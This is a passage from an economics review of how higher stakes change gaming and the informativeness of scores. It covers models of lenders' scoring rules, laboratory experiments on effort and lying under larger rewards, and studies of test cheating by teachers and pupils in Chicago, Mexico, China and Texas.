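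Lenders also trust a score more when it is harder to game, which increases the reward for gaming it. If gaming becomes twice as costly, so that the effective s drops from 2 to 1, the fixed-point slope rises from 0.5 to 0.68 and each point of the score counts for more. Gaming still falls by about a third here. But Gans and Kominers, in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that partly protecting a metric from gaming can increase gaming where evaluations set prices, such as wages or credit terms, because trust in the metric may grow faster than its exposure to gaming shrinks. They find that this never happens where evaluations assign a fixed number of places by rank.

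Gaming's share of the response does not change here. Because η does not depend on the stakes, gaming accounts for any rise in scores entirely, at both s = 1 and s = 2. The claim about information can therefore hold even where the claim about gaming's share fails.

### Why a flatter rule does better

The lender loses less with a slope lower than the fixed point's, even though its rule fits its data perfectly at the fixed point. In the worked example, the total loss is (1 − β)² + s²β⁴, and the slope that minimizes it solves 2s²β³ + β = 1.

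| Stakes s | Fixed-point slope | Variation in η explained | Loss | Best slope | Variation in η explained | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 | 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 59% | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 28% | 0.77 |

Misallocation is at its minimum of zero at the fixed point, so a small move away from it adds very little. Lost information, however, falls steadily as the slope falls. At s = 1, lowering the slope from 0.682 to 0.67 reduces lost information by about 0.008 and adds about 0.0006 in misallocation. The lender should keep lowering the slope to 0.59, where the two effects balance.

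If a lender keeps to 0.59, its own data show a slope of 0.74, and any analyst it employs can prove that it is underusing the score. If it switches to 0.74 without warning after borrowers have acted, its loss drops from 0.29 to 0.26. But borrowers will expect 0.74 the next time and game accordingly, and further re-fitting takes the lender back to 0.68. The lender therefore gains from the flatter rule only if borrowers believe that it will keep to 0.59 despite its analysts' evidence.

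The rule has to be less sensitive to the score, which is different from being stricter. The bank in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model either lends or refuses, and it responds to gaming by raising its cutoff. A lender that can vary the size of the loan can instead make each point of the score change the loan by less.

How much commitment helps depends on who does the gaming. In the table, it reduces the loss by 9% at s = 1 and by less at higher stakes. When η and γ are uncorrelated, the best slope is always at least 79% of the fixed-point slope, so the two rules never differ greatly. Frankel and Kartik also construct a case in which the people with the highest η have almost exactly the lowest γ. At one particular level of stakes, the fixed point is then barely better than ignoring the data, while the best rule is nearly perfect. This result requires very specific parameter values, so the smaller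 gains in the table seem a better guide.

A flatter rule doesn't remove the effect of stakes either. Even under the best rule, doubling s reduces the explained share of η's variation from 74% to 59%. Frankel and Kartik prove that the minimum loss always rises with m.

### Why competing lenders cannot hold to it

Suppose many small lenders share the same borrowers, s is 1, and all of them use the slope of 0.59. Borrowers respond to what the whole market rewards, so one small lender's slope hardly affects their behaviour. That lender can switch to 0.74 and cut its loss from 0.29 to 0.26. Every other lender has the same reason to switch, and as they do, gaming increases until the market's slope reaches 0.68 and everyone's loss is 0.32. A lender that then returns to 0.59 alone has a loss of 0.33, because it uses the data badly and borrowers game as much as before.

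Frankel and Kartik therefore predict that a competitive market will reach the fixed point, while a government or a group of colluding firms might bring about the flatter rule. A search engine as large as Google is better able to adopt the flatter rule, since websites tailor their pages to its ranking in particular. Colleges are more like the small lenders. Frankel and Kartik suggest that admissions will be less accurate the more competitive the college sector is, but this is an extrapolation, since their model doesn't vary the number of colleges.

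Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, found a partial substitute for commitment. A scoring company sees several features of a borrower, such as the length of their credit history and the share of their available credit they use, and gives lenders a single score. Borrowers can lower that share by spreading their spending over more cards. The company can underweight a feature to discourage people from distorting it, and overweight others so that the score is still right on average. Lenders would like to undo the underweighting, but they can't tell from the score how much each feature contributed. This wouldn't work with only one feature, because lenders could rescale the score.

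In Ball's model, lenders make more accurate decisions when they see only the company's score than when they see everything. They would do better still if they could commit to a rule themselves. Under a restriction on how the features are correlated, the company underweights a feature more when people differ more in their ability to distort it. It also underweights a feature more when the feature is more informative about quality, because lenders would otherwise rely on those features most. The remedy depends on the company committing to its scoring rule. Ball's example is FICO, whose credit score has about 90% of the American market. A scoring company with close rivals might find it harder to withhold information that lenders want.

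### When information survives higher stakes

In the lender's example, everything borrowers do to their scores is gaming. Suppose they also respond by improving, and differ as widely in how much they improve as in how much they game, with no correlation between the two. True quality then has a variance of 1 + s²β², and the score has a variance of 1 + 2s²β². As stakes rise, the score still explains less of the variation in true quality, but the share is two thirds when sβ = 1 and never falls below half. A decision-maker who benefits from the effort itself, such as an employer, would also want a steeper rule than one chosen only for accuracy.

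If everybody games equally well, the measure can keep all its information, as it did when the schools each gained 9 points by gaming. If γ is 3 for every borrower, the lender can subtract 3sβ from each score and recover η exactly, however high the stakes. The borrowers still can't stop gaming, because the lender would also subtract 3sβ from the score of anyone who stopped, and so underrate them by that amount.

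That result requires scores that can keep rising. Frankel and Kartik's appendix models a test with only two scores, pass and fail. Suppose half of all applicants deserve a pass and should get an allocation of 1, the others should get 0, and faking a pass costs 0.3. A naive lender gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so everyone passes. After re-fitting, it gives 0.5 for a pass, because half of those who pass are genuine. Faking is still worthwhile, so the lender learns nothing from the result, and its loss is 0.25. If it instead commits to 0.65 for a pass and 0.35 for a fail, applicants gain nothing by faking and the loss falls to about 0.12. With the stakes doubled, the gap between the two allocations would have to shrink to 0.15, and the loss would be 0.18. Committing to a flatter rule helps much more here than in the earlier example, even though everyone who fakes is equally good at it.

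A measure can also stay informative when better people find the measured action easier. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of education as a signal to employers, workers differ only in ability, and abler workers find each extra year of study less of a burden. Each level of ability then chooses a different amount of study, because the extra study needed to match the next level up would be a greater burden than the reward justifies. Employers can infer ability exactly from study, whatever the stakes, and committing to a flatter rule would not make them more accurate. The lender can't do the same because borrowers differ in two ways but each has only one score, which can be high because of high η or high γ.

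Even when a signal reveals ability perfectly, people can use up much of the reward in earning it. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) calculates how much. In the textbook case, a worker of ability θ (theta) gains sθ from being recognized as such, and a signal of size a costs them a/θ. The worker chooses a = sθ²/2, which costs sθ/2, or half the reward. A worker with θ = 2 spends 1 to gain 2 when s = 1, and spends 2 to gain 4 when s = 2. Doubling s therefore doubles the waste without changing its share of the reward, much like gaming in the school with quadratic costs.

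The wasted share doesn't depend on the stakes whenever the cost of the signal is the product of one term for its size and another for the worker's type. With other costs, the share can rise or fall as the stakes rise. It can also depend on the number of rivals. In one version with a single prize and N contestants, the wasted share is (N − 1)/N, which is 50% for two contestants and 90% for ten.

Gaming ability may also be correlated with true quality. Pupils from richer families tend to have better schooling and better test coaching. If the correlation between η and γ is 0.5 in the worked example, the score explains 75% of the variation in η when sβ = 1, compared with 50% with no correlation. As incentives grow without limit, that share falls towards 25% instead of zero. The correlation could equally be negative, since sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. With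 a correlation of −0.5, if a shopping site kept its slope at 1 while s rose to 3, a higher rating would on average indicate a worse product.

Some decision-makers value gaming ability (γ) itself. A college, for example, may value whatever makes a pupil study hard for a test. Frankel and Kartik let the target be a weighted mix of η and γ, assuming the two are uncorrelated. The argument for a flatter rule then holds only if the weight on γ is below a threshold, 38% at s = 1 and 50% at s = 2. Above the threshold, the best rule is steeper than the fixed point because stronger incentives reveal more about the target.

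*Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studies Brazil, where a test of school quality became the entrance exam for elite universities, in some states earlier than in others. When the stakes rose, private-school pupils pulled further ahead, which fits with more test preparation. Yet the scores became better at predicting who would stay in college and graduate, with correlations roughly 10–30% higher. If true quality means academic potential, this is evidence against the claim that higher stakes make a measure less informative. It doesn't contradict the theorem in *Muddled Information*, which is about natural actions, meaning what people would do without the stakes. A bright pupil who makes little effort on a test that doesn't count has a low natural action, so the low-stakes score understates that pupil's academic potential.

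## Laboratory evidence on reward size, effort and cheating

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the stakes and assign people to them at random, so they can measure how improvement and gaming each change with the stakes more cleanly than anyone can in a school or a company. However, they nearly always use separate tasks to measure the two. In some tasks cheating is impossible, so higher scores must come from better work. In others the honest result depends only on luck, so results clearly better than chance must come from lying.

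### Effort rises more than accuracy

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave reasoning problems to 1,236 university students in Nairobi. A correct answer could earn some students 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) and others 13,000, more than the median student's monthly income.

The problems all have tempting wrong answers. In one question from the cognitive reflection test, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. One base-rate problem asks how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer if 1% of women have it. The scan detects 80% of cases but also flags 9.6% of healthy women. The answer is about 8%, and most people guess far too high. In the Wason selection task, people decide which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule holds. Enke and colleagues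 used both an abstract and a more intuitive version of the base-rate problem and the selection task. The intuitive selection task was about checking drinkers' ages in a bar.

| Task | Correct with small bonus | Change in time spent with large bonus | Change in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection test | 38% | +35% | +9.9 |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | +47% | −2.7 |
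| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | +52% | +7.5 |
| Selection task, abstract | 19% | +30% | −4.8 |
| Selection task, intuitive | 59% | +28% | +2.8 |

Only the improvement on the reflection test was statistically significant. On the two abstract tasks, the data rule out an improvement of more than about 4 points. In a sixth task, students estimated quantities after seeing an irrelevant number. The large bonus made them spend 24% longer, but the irrelevant number influenced their estimates just as much. Across all the tasks, a hundredfold increase in stakes raised the time spent by 39%.

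Enke and colleagues also asked 68 people trained in experimental economics to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25% from no bonus to the small bonus, and by another 25% from the small bonus to the large one. They seem to have overestimated how much effort helps. Among students with the same bonus, an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. To solve the harder problems, students have to see them in the right way, and trying harder for a few minutes doesn't often help them do that. The reflection test is different because anyone who checks the tempting answer can see that it's wrong.

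Higher stakes did improve decisions in an experiment on strategic games. In *Incentives and Strategic Behaviour*, Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves (2020) had more than 1,600 people online make a single choice against an opponent, for a high or a low bonus. Players can solve each game by ruling out bad options, then ruling out options that only made sense if the opponent might choose a bad one, and so on. This takes two steps in the easier game and three in the harder one. With the high bonus, people thought for over 40% longer, chose fewer plainly bad options and more often chose the option that takes two steps of reasoning, which solves the easier game. In the harder game, the high bonus did not make people any more likely to find the three-step solution. This fits the Nairobi results quite well, since in both experiments higher stakes helped where people were able to take the missing step.

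*Financial Incentives and Performance* (Cala, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis that combined 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies by converting them to partial correlations, a common scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.046. Positive, statistically significant estimates appeared to be almost three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, and correcting for this reduced the average to about 0.02. The corrected average for laboratory studies was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14). If two groups of equal size differ only in pay, a correlation of 0.07 means that their average scores are about 0.14 standard deviations apart, compared with the improvement of about 0.2 standard deviations on the reflection test in Nairobi.

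Larger rewards did no better than smaller ones in this collection (0.038 against 0.056, before any correction). This is weaker evidence than the Nairobi experiment because it compares studies that also differed in their tasks and participants. The overall average combines school grades, games, paid work and blood donations, so it is a poor guide to any one of them.

These results suggest that genuine performance responds only slightly to reward size in an experiment lasting about an hour. If that held in organizations too, even a modest increase in gaming would raise its share of measured performance. But students in a laboratory must rely on the skills they already have, whereas a school with a permanent bonus can retrain its teachers or hire better ones.

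### How experimenters measure lying

In a *die-roll task*, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and earns more for higher numbers, say $1 for a one and $6 for a six. The experimenter usually can't tell whether any one person lied. But honest reports would average 3.5, so a clearly higher average across many people reveals lying. *Coin-flip tasks* work the same way with two outcomes, one of which pays.

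A *sender–receiver game* involves a second participant. The sender sees that option A would pay, for instance, $6 to the sender and $5 to the receiver, while option B would pay $5 to the sender and $6 to the receiver. The receiver doesn't see these amounts and has to choose an option after reading a message from the sender. A sender who writes that A is better for the receiver is lying, and gains at the receiver's expense if the receiver believes it.

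In *The Truth About Lies*, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig pooled results from all three tasks: die rolls, coin flips and sender–receiver games. They also included a fourth, in which people count how many number puzzles they have solved, but there an honest miscount can look like a lie. Their abstract reports 565 experiments and 44,050 choices, although they analysed 558 experiments. The average die report was equivalent to 4.24 on a six-sided die. In coin-flip tasks, people claimed to have won about 66% of the time instead of the expected 50%, so roughly a third of those who had lost said they had won. In sender–receiver games, 51% of messages were false. Most people therefore pass up at least some money they could have had by lying.

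### Where reward size matters

In 33 of these studies, the experimenters randomly assigned people to a higher or lower reward and kept everything else the same. Gerlach and colleagues found that higher rewards led to more lying in sender–receiver games, but not in die-roll or coin-flip tasks. In *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019), Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond tested a range of theories of lying against pooled data and also found that lying in reporting tasks hardly depends on the reward.

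Even for sender–receiver games, the dose-response evidence is weak. Gerlach and colleagues found that people lied more when pay increased, but larger increases in pay did not lead to larger increases in lying, whether measured in dollars or as a multiple. Across all the sender–receiver experiments, each extra dollar the sender could gain was associated with about one percentage point more false messages, and each extra dollar the receiver could lose with about one point fewer. In many of these games the sender's gain is the receiver's loss, so the two effects would roughly cancel if both amounts rose together.

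*Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on Data Colada, a blog where three psychologists check published research, criticizes this meta-analysis for comparing the average proportion of liars in die-roll tasks (52%) with that in coin-flip tasks (30%). The studies behind those averages differ in much more than the task. One die-roll study tested 12 Franciscan nuns, none of whom seems to have lied for money. Another study went into the data as showing that everybody lied, because it counted only people who had chosen a game that allowed cheating over a better-paid one that didn't. One paper contributed 48 of the 163 coin-flip results, because its researchers ran three versions of the experiment in each of 16 countries. The prize was a Lindt chocolate, and only about 18% of people lied for it. Counting that paper once would raise the coin-flip average from 30% to 35%.

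Gerlach and colleagues accepted two of the corrections and replied that the gap between the tasks shrinks only from 22 to 20 points. This doesn't really answer the objection, because a gap can remain after every correction and still come from the choice of participants and prizes. The result on reward size is more reliable because each of the 33 studies compared people who did the same task in the same place, so differences in participants or type of prize can't explain a difference between high and low pay.

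Across the coin-flip studies, each extra dollar went with about half a percentage point more lying, but this link disappeared in the studies that assigned the reward at random. The chocolates may help explain the discrepancy. A large block of results with a tiny prize and little lying could produce that pattern even if the size of the prize made no difference.

### Larger rewards and different kinds of people

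Reward size can have no effect on cheating on average even if cheating rises and then falls as rewards grow. Balasubramanian, Bennett and Pierce (2017), in *The wages of dishonesty*, asked online workers in India to flip six coins and paid them for each head they reported. Cheating increased as the rate rose from $0.50 to $3 per head, then declined as the rate rose to $5. The highest payments were more than these workers earned in an average day.

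Balasubramanian and colleagues explain the decline by supposing that people have a satisfactory amount in mind, and that their discomfort with lying grows faster than the size of the lie. Suppose a worker wants $15 and honestly flips three heads. At $3 a head, the worker has to invent two more to reach $15. At $5 a head, the honest result is already enough. At $0.50 a head, even six heads would bring in only $3, so there is little temptation to lie.

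A decline in false heads doesn't necessarily save the employer money. If the average worker falsely reported 1.5 heads at $3 each but only one at $5, there would be less gaming at the higher rate, but the employer would pay $5 per worker for false heads instead of $4.50.

People can also respond to larger rewards in opposite ways. Hilbig and Thielmann (2017) had the same people do repeated die-roll tasks for different rewards, some over €100, and found four types. "Corruptible individuals" cheated more as the reward rose, while "small sinners" tended to cheat less. "Brazen liars" cheated for practically any reward, and honest people did not cheat even for the largest ones. Suppose 15 people in a group of 100 start lying when the reward goes up and 15 others stop. An experimenter comparing averages would conclude that the reward made no difference. But the false reports would now come from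 people willing to lie for large sums, and ranking the group by its reports would produce a different order.

Rahwan, Hauser and colleagues (2018) also studied high stakes, and the subtitle of their paper, *High stakes*, summarizes the results as "a little more cheating, a lot less charity".

### Fear of exposure

People might lie no more for $50 than for $5 because they feel guiltier about a lie that earns more, or because they worry more about looking like a liar when they claim a large sum. If only the second reason applies, people should lie more for the larger sum when nobody could possibly find out.

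Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, compared an ordinary cheating game with a "mind game", in which the truth depends on something only the participant knows, such as a number they thought of before rolling a die. Even a hidden camera could not expose a lie about that. Higher pay did not increase lying in the ordinary game, which matched the usual result. In the mind game, people lied more overall, and their lying increased with the pay. This is fairly strong evidence that fear of exposure, not conscience alone, stops lying from rising with pay in the ordinary game.

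In *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior* (Le Maux, Masclet and Necker, 2021), 560 participants in France each played 20 rounds of a game in which they opened boxes on a screen and reported the number in the first box. The experimenters could see the true number. The lowest pay scale ran from 10 to 60 cents, and the other two paid 10 and 40 times as much. Among people who heard nothing about how others behaved, the tenfold increase barely changed the share who lied in an average round (32.5% on the lowest scale and 31.6% on the middle one), but the share was only 20% on the highest scale, where a six was worth €24. Telling people how many others in their group had lied made little difference to this pattern.

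In their model, people lie when the extra money outweighs their moral aversion to lying plus a concern for reputation that grows with the amount they claim. The model also includes beliefs about how many others lie. Suppose a lie brings in x more euros and the worry about looking like a liar is as bad as losing x²/10 euros. The net temptation is then x − x²/10, which is 1.6 at €2, 2.5 at €5 and 1.6 again at €8. People lie if this exceeds their moral aversion, so an experiment testing only €2 and €8 would find the same number of liars at both. If nobody could find out, the worry would disappear and the temptation would be x, which grows with pay, as it did in the mind game.

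Fear of exposure may not fully explain the honesty on the highest scale. Participants might have felt grateful for such generous pay, or felt worse about taking a large sum from the experimenters. Le Maux and colleagues could not separate these possibilities. They do note that when other researchers compared versions of the same game, people lied less when the experimenter could observe the true number.

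Outside the laboratory, Cohn and colleagues (2019) found that people were more likely to return a lost wallet if it contained more money. But more money increased both the finder's gain from keeping the wallet and the owner's loss, as higher stakes do in many sender–receiver games. A school that inflates its scores to win a bonus usually has no such identifiable victim.

If the exposure account is right, raising the reward should increase cheating most where nobody can check, as in Campbell's example of police who left complaints unrecorded when there was no independent record. Where people think somebody might check, a higher reward could leave cheating unchanged or even reduce it. Ordinary die-roll tasks, in which cheating hardly changes with the size of the reward, would then be a poor guide to measures that people can inflate without leaving a trace.

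### Targets, piece rates and tournaments

How pay is tied to measured performance can affect cheating even when the amounts are similar. In *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, Cadsby, Song and Tapon had 158 Canadian business and economics students make words from jumbled letters in seven one-minute rounds. Under a piece rate, students earned $0.40 per word. Under a target, they earned $3.60 for each round in which they made at least nine words, and nothing otherwise. In a tournament, they earned $3.60 for each round in which they scored in roughly the top 15% of their session.

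Another student marked each workbook, but its owner could overrule the marks before reporting a total and collecting the money. The experimenters later used a unique set of letters in a final trial round to match each anonymous report to its workbook, so they knew how many correct words each student had made and how many they had claimed.

Students made about the same number of correct words under all three schemes, but they over-claimed more than two and a half times as many under the target as under either other scheme. Some of these over-claims were probably mistakes, since about a quarter of the cases in which students under the target overruled a correct mark earned them nothing. The difference between the schemes remained after Cadsby and colleagues subtracted under-claims to allow for carelessness.

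A student who makes exactly nine words earns $3.60 under both the target and the piece rate. But a student with eight words gains $3.60 from one false word under the target and only $0.40 under the piece rate, so the target makes the stakes nine times as high. A student with three words gains nothing from a single false word under the target. As these incentives would suggest, students cheated most when they were close to the target, and each further word they fell short reduced the odds of cheating by about three quarters.

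The tournament offered the same prize as the target, yet students over-claimed much less. They didn't know how many words they would need to win, so they couldn't be sure a given lie would be enough. A successful lie also took the prize from a fellow student rather than from the experimenters. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered more.

A piece rate won't always produce less cheating than a target. In the model that Cadsby and colleagues use, some people feel guilty about lying at all but hardly any guiltier about a bigger lie. If they decide to lie under a piece rate, each extra word they falsely claim earns them more money, whereas under a target they have no reason to claim more than the nine words required.

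Their experiment is unusual because it measured honest work and cheating in the same units. False claims made up a larger share of the reported words under the target than under the piece rate, which comes close to the share claim. However, the experiment varied the form of pay, not its level, and had no unpaid group from which to calculate a gain. Each scheme had only one session, with 50 to 56 students, so anything peculiar to that session, such as a few friends encouraging each other to cheat, would look like an effect of the scheme.

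### From anonymous lies to organizations

Gerlach and colleagues included only experiments in which people made a single anonymous decision and nobody could punish them for lying. Organizations differ from these experiments in ways that could make cheating more or less common. Employees may lose their jobs if caught, and they have to face their colleagues the next day. But they also get many chances to cheat, and people seem to become less honest with practice. Le Maux and colleagues found that, among participants who heard nothing about others, the proportion of liars was 8 to 11 percentage points higher in the last five rounds than in the first five, at every level of pay.

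Lying about a die roll also takes no skill or effort, so these laboratory tasks leave out the initial effort of learning a trick, which is worthwhile only if the bonus is large enough. The tasks can show how conscience and fear of exposure change with the stakes, but not whether people become more inventive at cheating.

Reluctance to lie reduces cheating in a die-roll task, but it might do nothing to restrain gaming that involves no lie, such as drilling pupils on a test's layout.

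High stakes also change who takes part. A company with very large bonuses may attract more of Hilbig and Thielmann's corruptible individuals, and if it promotes people on their reported results, it will tend to promote those who exaggerate. Experimenters who assign pay at random exclude this effect because they want to know how the same sort of people behave at different levels of pay.

Finally, people rolling a die couldn't earn more by working harder, and students solving reasoning problems in Nairobi had little chance to cheat. Combining the effort and cheating curves assumes that people would respond the same way if they could do both. Employees usually can, as could pupils in Mexico whom researchers paid for their test scores, and a higher reward might lead them to spend more time on one and less on the other.

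## School tests before and after the stakes rose

Some education authorities have kept records of a test for years before and after raising its stakes, so researchers can compare the two periods. But hardly anyone admits to cheating, so researchers have to infer it from answers and scores.

### Detecting cheating in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who altered answer sheets or gave pupils the answers. They had every answer that Chicago pupils in third to seventh grade gave from 1993 to 2000 on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test of reading and mathematics.

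One sign of cheating is a jump in scores that disappears the next year, because pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's average gain from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), did the same for those pupils' gain the following year, and calculated

(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)².

A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next gets 1.71. An excellent teacher's class that also ranks at 0.95 but makes an ordinary gain the next year, at 0.50, gets only 1.15.

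The other sign is a pattern in the pupils' answers, because a teacher in a hurry tends to change the same run of questions for many pupils. Jacob and Levitt therefore searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to have arisen by chance. They also checked how similar the answers were overall, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

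In most classrooms, suspicious answers are only weakly related to a jump and then a fall in scores. Among classrooms with the most suspicious answers, however, the proportion with this score pattern rises steeply. Jacob and Levitt calculated how many of these classrooms would show the pattern if the weak relationship still held, and counted the excess as cheating. They estimated that 4–5% of classrooms cheated on at least one of four tests each year. By their strictest definition, the rate on any single test was 1.1%.

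In 2002 the school district let them check the method by retesting over 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the official test. They chose most of the classrooms based on students' answers and score gains, and the rest at random.

| Classrooms | Reading gain, official test | Reading gain, retest | Maths gain, official test | Maths gain, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely cheaters | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
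| Suspicious answers, no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gain, no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

On the retest, the classes that had likely cheated lost 56% of their reading gain and 36% of their maths gain. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns kept almost all of their gains, so the method can distinguish good teaching from cheating.

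The method misses a lot of cheating, though. When Jacob and Levitt altered three answers for a quarter of a class in their own data, it caught this only 4% of the time. Even with six answers altered for half the class, it caught fewer than 60% of cases, so their estimates of cheating are closer to a minimum.

### Who cheated when the stakes rose

Before 1996, Chicago used test scores mainly to tell parents and teachers how a child was doing. The district then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it could replace the staff of a school that didn't improve. From spring 1997, third- and sixth-graders also had to reach minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up a grade.

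Averaged over all classrooms, cheating rose by 0.2 percentage points with probation and 0.1 with the promotion rule, and neither rise was statistically significant. But both policies mainly threatened weak classrooms. In classrooms where pupils' earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, one policy raised cheating by 0.43 points and the other by 0.65, large increases from a baseline of 1.1%. Jacob and Levitt attribute the smaller rise to probation and the larger one to the promotion rule, but the coefficients in their table imply the reverse. Classrooms one standard deviation above average showed no significant change.

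The comparison with strong classrooms is fairly good evidence that higher stakes increased the amount of gaming. Those classrooms took the same tests in the same years and had similar chances to cheat, so cheating should have risen there too if it had simply become easier across Chicago. Teachers were also most likely to cheat for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, who were close to the norm used to decide probation.

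The threat had this effect without being carried out. The district did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation during these years, and the promotion rule had no direct consequences for teachers' pay. The estimates assume a straight-line relationship between pupils' earlier scores and the policies' effect on cheating, so they can't show whether cheating rises faster or levels off as the threat grows.

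In Mexico, researchers assigned the stakes at random. A high-school programme called Aligning Learning Incentives paid pupils in some schools for improving in mathematics, paid teachers in others, and paid pupils, teachers and administrators in a third group. To earn money, a pupil had to rise at least one level from the previous year, for example from Basic to Proficient.

Martinelli, Parker and colleagues (2018), in *Cheating and Incentives*, measured copying by comparing the answers of pupils in the same room with those of pupils in different rooms, whose answers could match only by coincidence. *Learning to cheat* (2018), the American Economic Association's summary of this research, reports that 5–7.5% of pupils cheated where nobody was paid. Where the programme paid pupils, 11% cheated in the first year, about 27% in the second and 30% in the third. The figures were nearly identical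 where it paid everyone.

Where the programme paid only teachers, cheating stayed close to the level in schools where it paid no one. State staff monitored the exam, so teachers had little chance to cheat. Pupils could still copy from one another, but they had no money to gain by it. Because the programme assigned schools to groups at random, the payments to pupils are the most likely reason cheating was higher in the schools where pupils were paid.

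The rise from 11% to 27% is harder to interpret. Pupils may not have known about the money in the first year, or not believed they would get it. If so, the stakes they perceived rose once the first payments arrived. But they may also have become better at copying, or seen others doing it. In one school, nobody in one classroom cheated while over 75% of pupils in another did, so local norms mattered a lot.

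Paying pupils doesn't always increase cheating. *Do Pay-for-Grades Programs Encourage Student Academic Cheating?* (2019) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 82 classrooms in 11 Chinese primary schools to a pay-for-grades programme or a comparison group. The researchers found a worrying amount of cheating overall but no relationship between cheating and the programme. Perhaps most pupils who were willing to cheat were already doing so, or perhaps younger children respond less to money.

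### How much of the gain was cheating

The American Economic Association's summary also reports that pupils gained about 65–72% of the Mexican programme's payments through cheating. This suggests that most of the money rewarded gaming, but the figure is a share of payments rather than points, and the summary does not explain the calculation.

When pupils are paid for reaching a level, the share of the payment due to cheating can differ a lot from the share of the points due to cheating. Suppose a pupil needs 10 more points to reach the next level, learns enough to gain 8, and copies answers worth another 3. The pupil would have earned nothing without copying, so one could attribute the whole payment to cheating, even though it accounts for only 3 of the 11 points, or 27%. If another pupil with the same target learns enough to gain 12 points and copies answers worth 5, cheating accounts for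 29% of the points but none of the payment, because the pupil would have reached the level anyway.

A share of payments measured at one level of stakes can't show whether higher stakes increase gaming's share of the gain either, because there is no other level to compare it with. The numbers of cheaters allow a rough comparison. By the third year, at least four times as many pupils cheated where the programme paid them as where it paid nobody. If the average cheater copied about as much in both cases, gaming added at least four times as many points where pupils were paid. Its share of the year's gain would then have stayed the same only if paid pupils had also learned at least four times as much mathematics as unpaid ones. That seems very unlikely, so paying pupils probably increased gaming's share. This doesn't show that doubling the payment would increase it again.

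Martinelli and colleagues still found some real learning after accounting for cheating. Behrman, Parker and Todd (2015), in *Aligning Learning Incentives of Students and Teachers*, found the largest effects on scores where pupils, teachers and administrators could all earn cash rewards, smaller effects where only pupils could, and none where only teachers could. Cheating was about equally common in the two groups where pupils could earn rewards, so the extra gain from rewarding staff as well probably didn't come from more copying, unless each cheater copied more. If it came from better teaching or more study, adding rewards for staff lowered the share of the gain that was due to cheating.

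In Chicago, changing pupils' answers can't explain much of the gain in an average classroom. If it added 16 points to the reading scores of 2% of classrooms, near the top of Jacob and Levitt's estimates for a single test, the citywide average would rise by about 0.3 points, compared with a typical yearly gain of about 14. Subtler gaming, such as drilling pupils on the test's layout, could have added far more without leaving suspicious answers.

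### Better teaching and exempted pupils in Texas

In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) followed Texas pupils into adulthood to learn whether higher test scores reflected real learning. Earnings at 25 were a useful check because schools had reasons to raise scores by any means available but no reason to manipulate what former pupils earned.

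Texas rated each high school by the tenth-grade exam pass rate of its lowest-scoring group of pupils in that group's worst subject, which was nearly always mathematics. To avoid the lowest rating, Low-Performing, a school needed a pass rate of 25% in 1995, and the standard then rose by 5 points a year to 50% in 2000. A school whose pass rate stayed at 38% therefore met the standard in 1997 but missed it in 1998. For the higher rating of Recognized, the standard rose from 70% to 80%.

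Deming and colleagues predicted each school's risk from its pupils' backgrounds and eighth-grade scores. They then compared year groups within the same school, some of which faced pressure over a rating while others were safe. The table shows the effects on pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam.

| Outcome for previously failing pupils | School at risk of Low-Performing | School close to Recognized |
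|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade maths on time | +4.7 points | −0.4 points (not significant) |
| Attended a four-year college | +1.9 points | −1.8 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 points | −0.7 points |
| Yearly earnings at 25 | +$298 | −$748 |
| Newly placed in special education | −0.3 points | +2.4 points |
| Maths courses passed | +0.07 | −0.11 |

The gains under threat of the lowest rating are small in absolute terms, but few of these pupils otherwise went to college, so the gains raised their usual rate of attending a four-year college by about 19% and of earning a degree by about 30%. Schools at risk taught these pupils more mathematics, including courses beyond the level of the exam, and appear to have assigned more staff to remedial classes. Neither kind of pressure had significant long-run effects on pupils who had passed their eighth-grade exams.

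Schools seeking the Recognized rating more than doubled the rate at which they newly placed weak pupils in special education, where pupils didn't count towards the rating. The pupils placed there no longer had to pass the exam to graduate, took less mathematics, and later earned less. True quality therefore fell for this group as the schools pursued a better rating, though Deming and colleagues found no significant overall effect on earnings in these schools.

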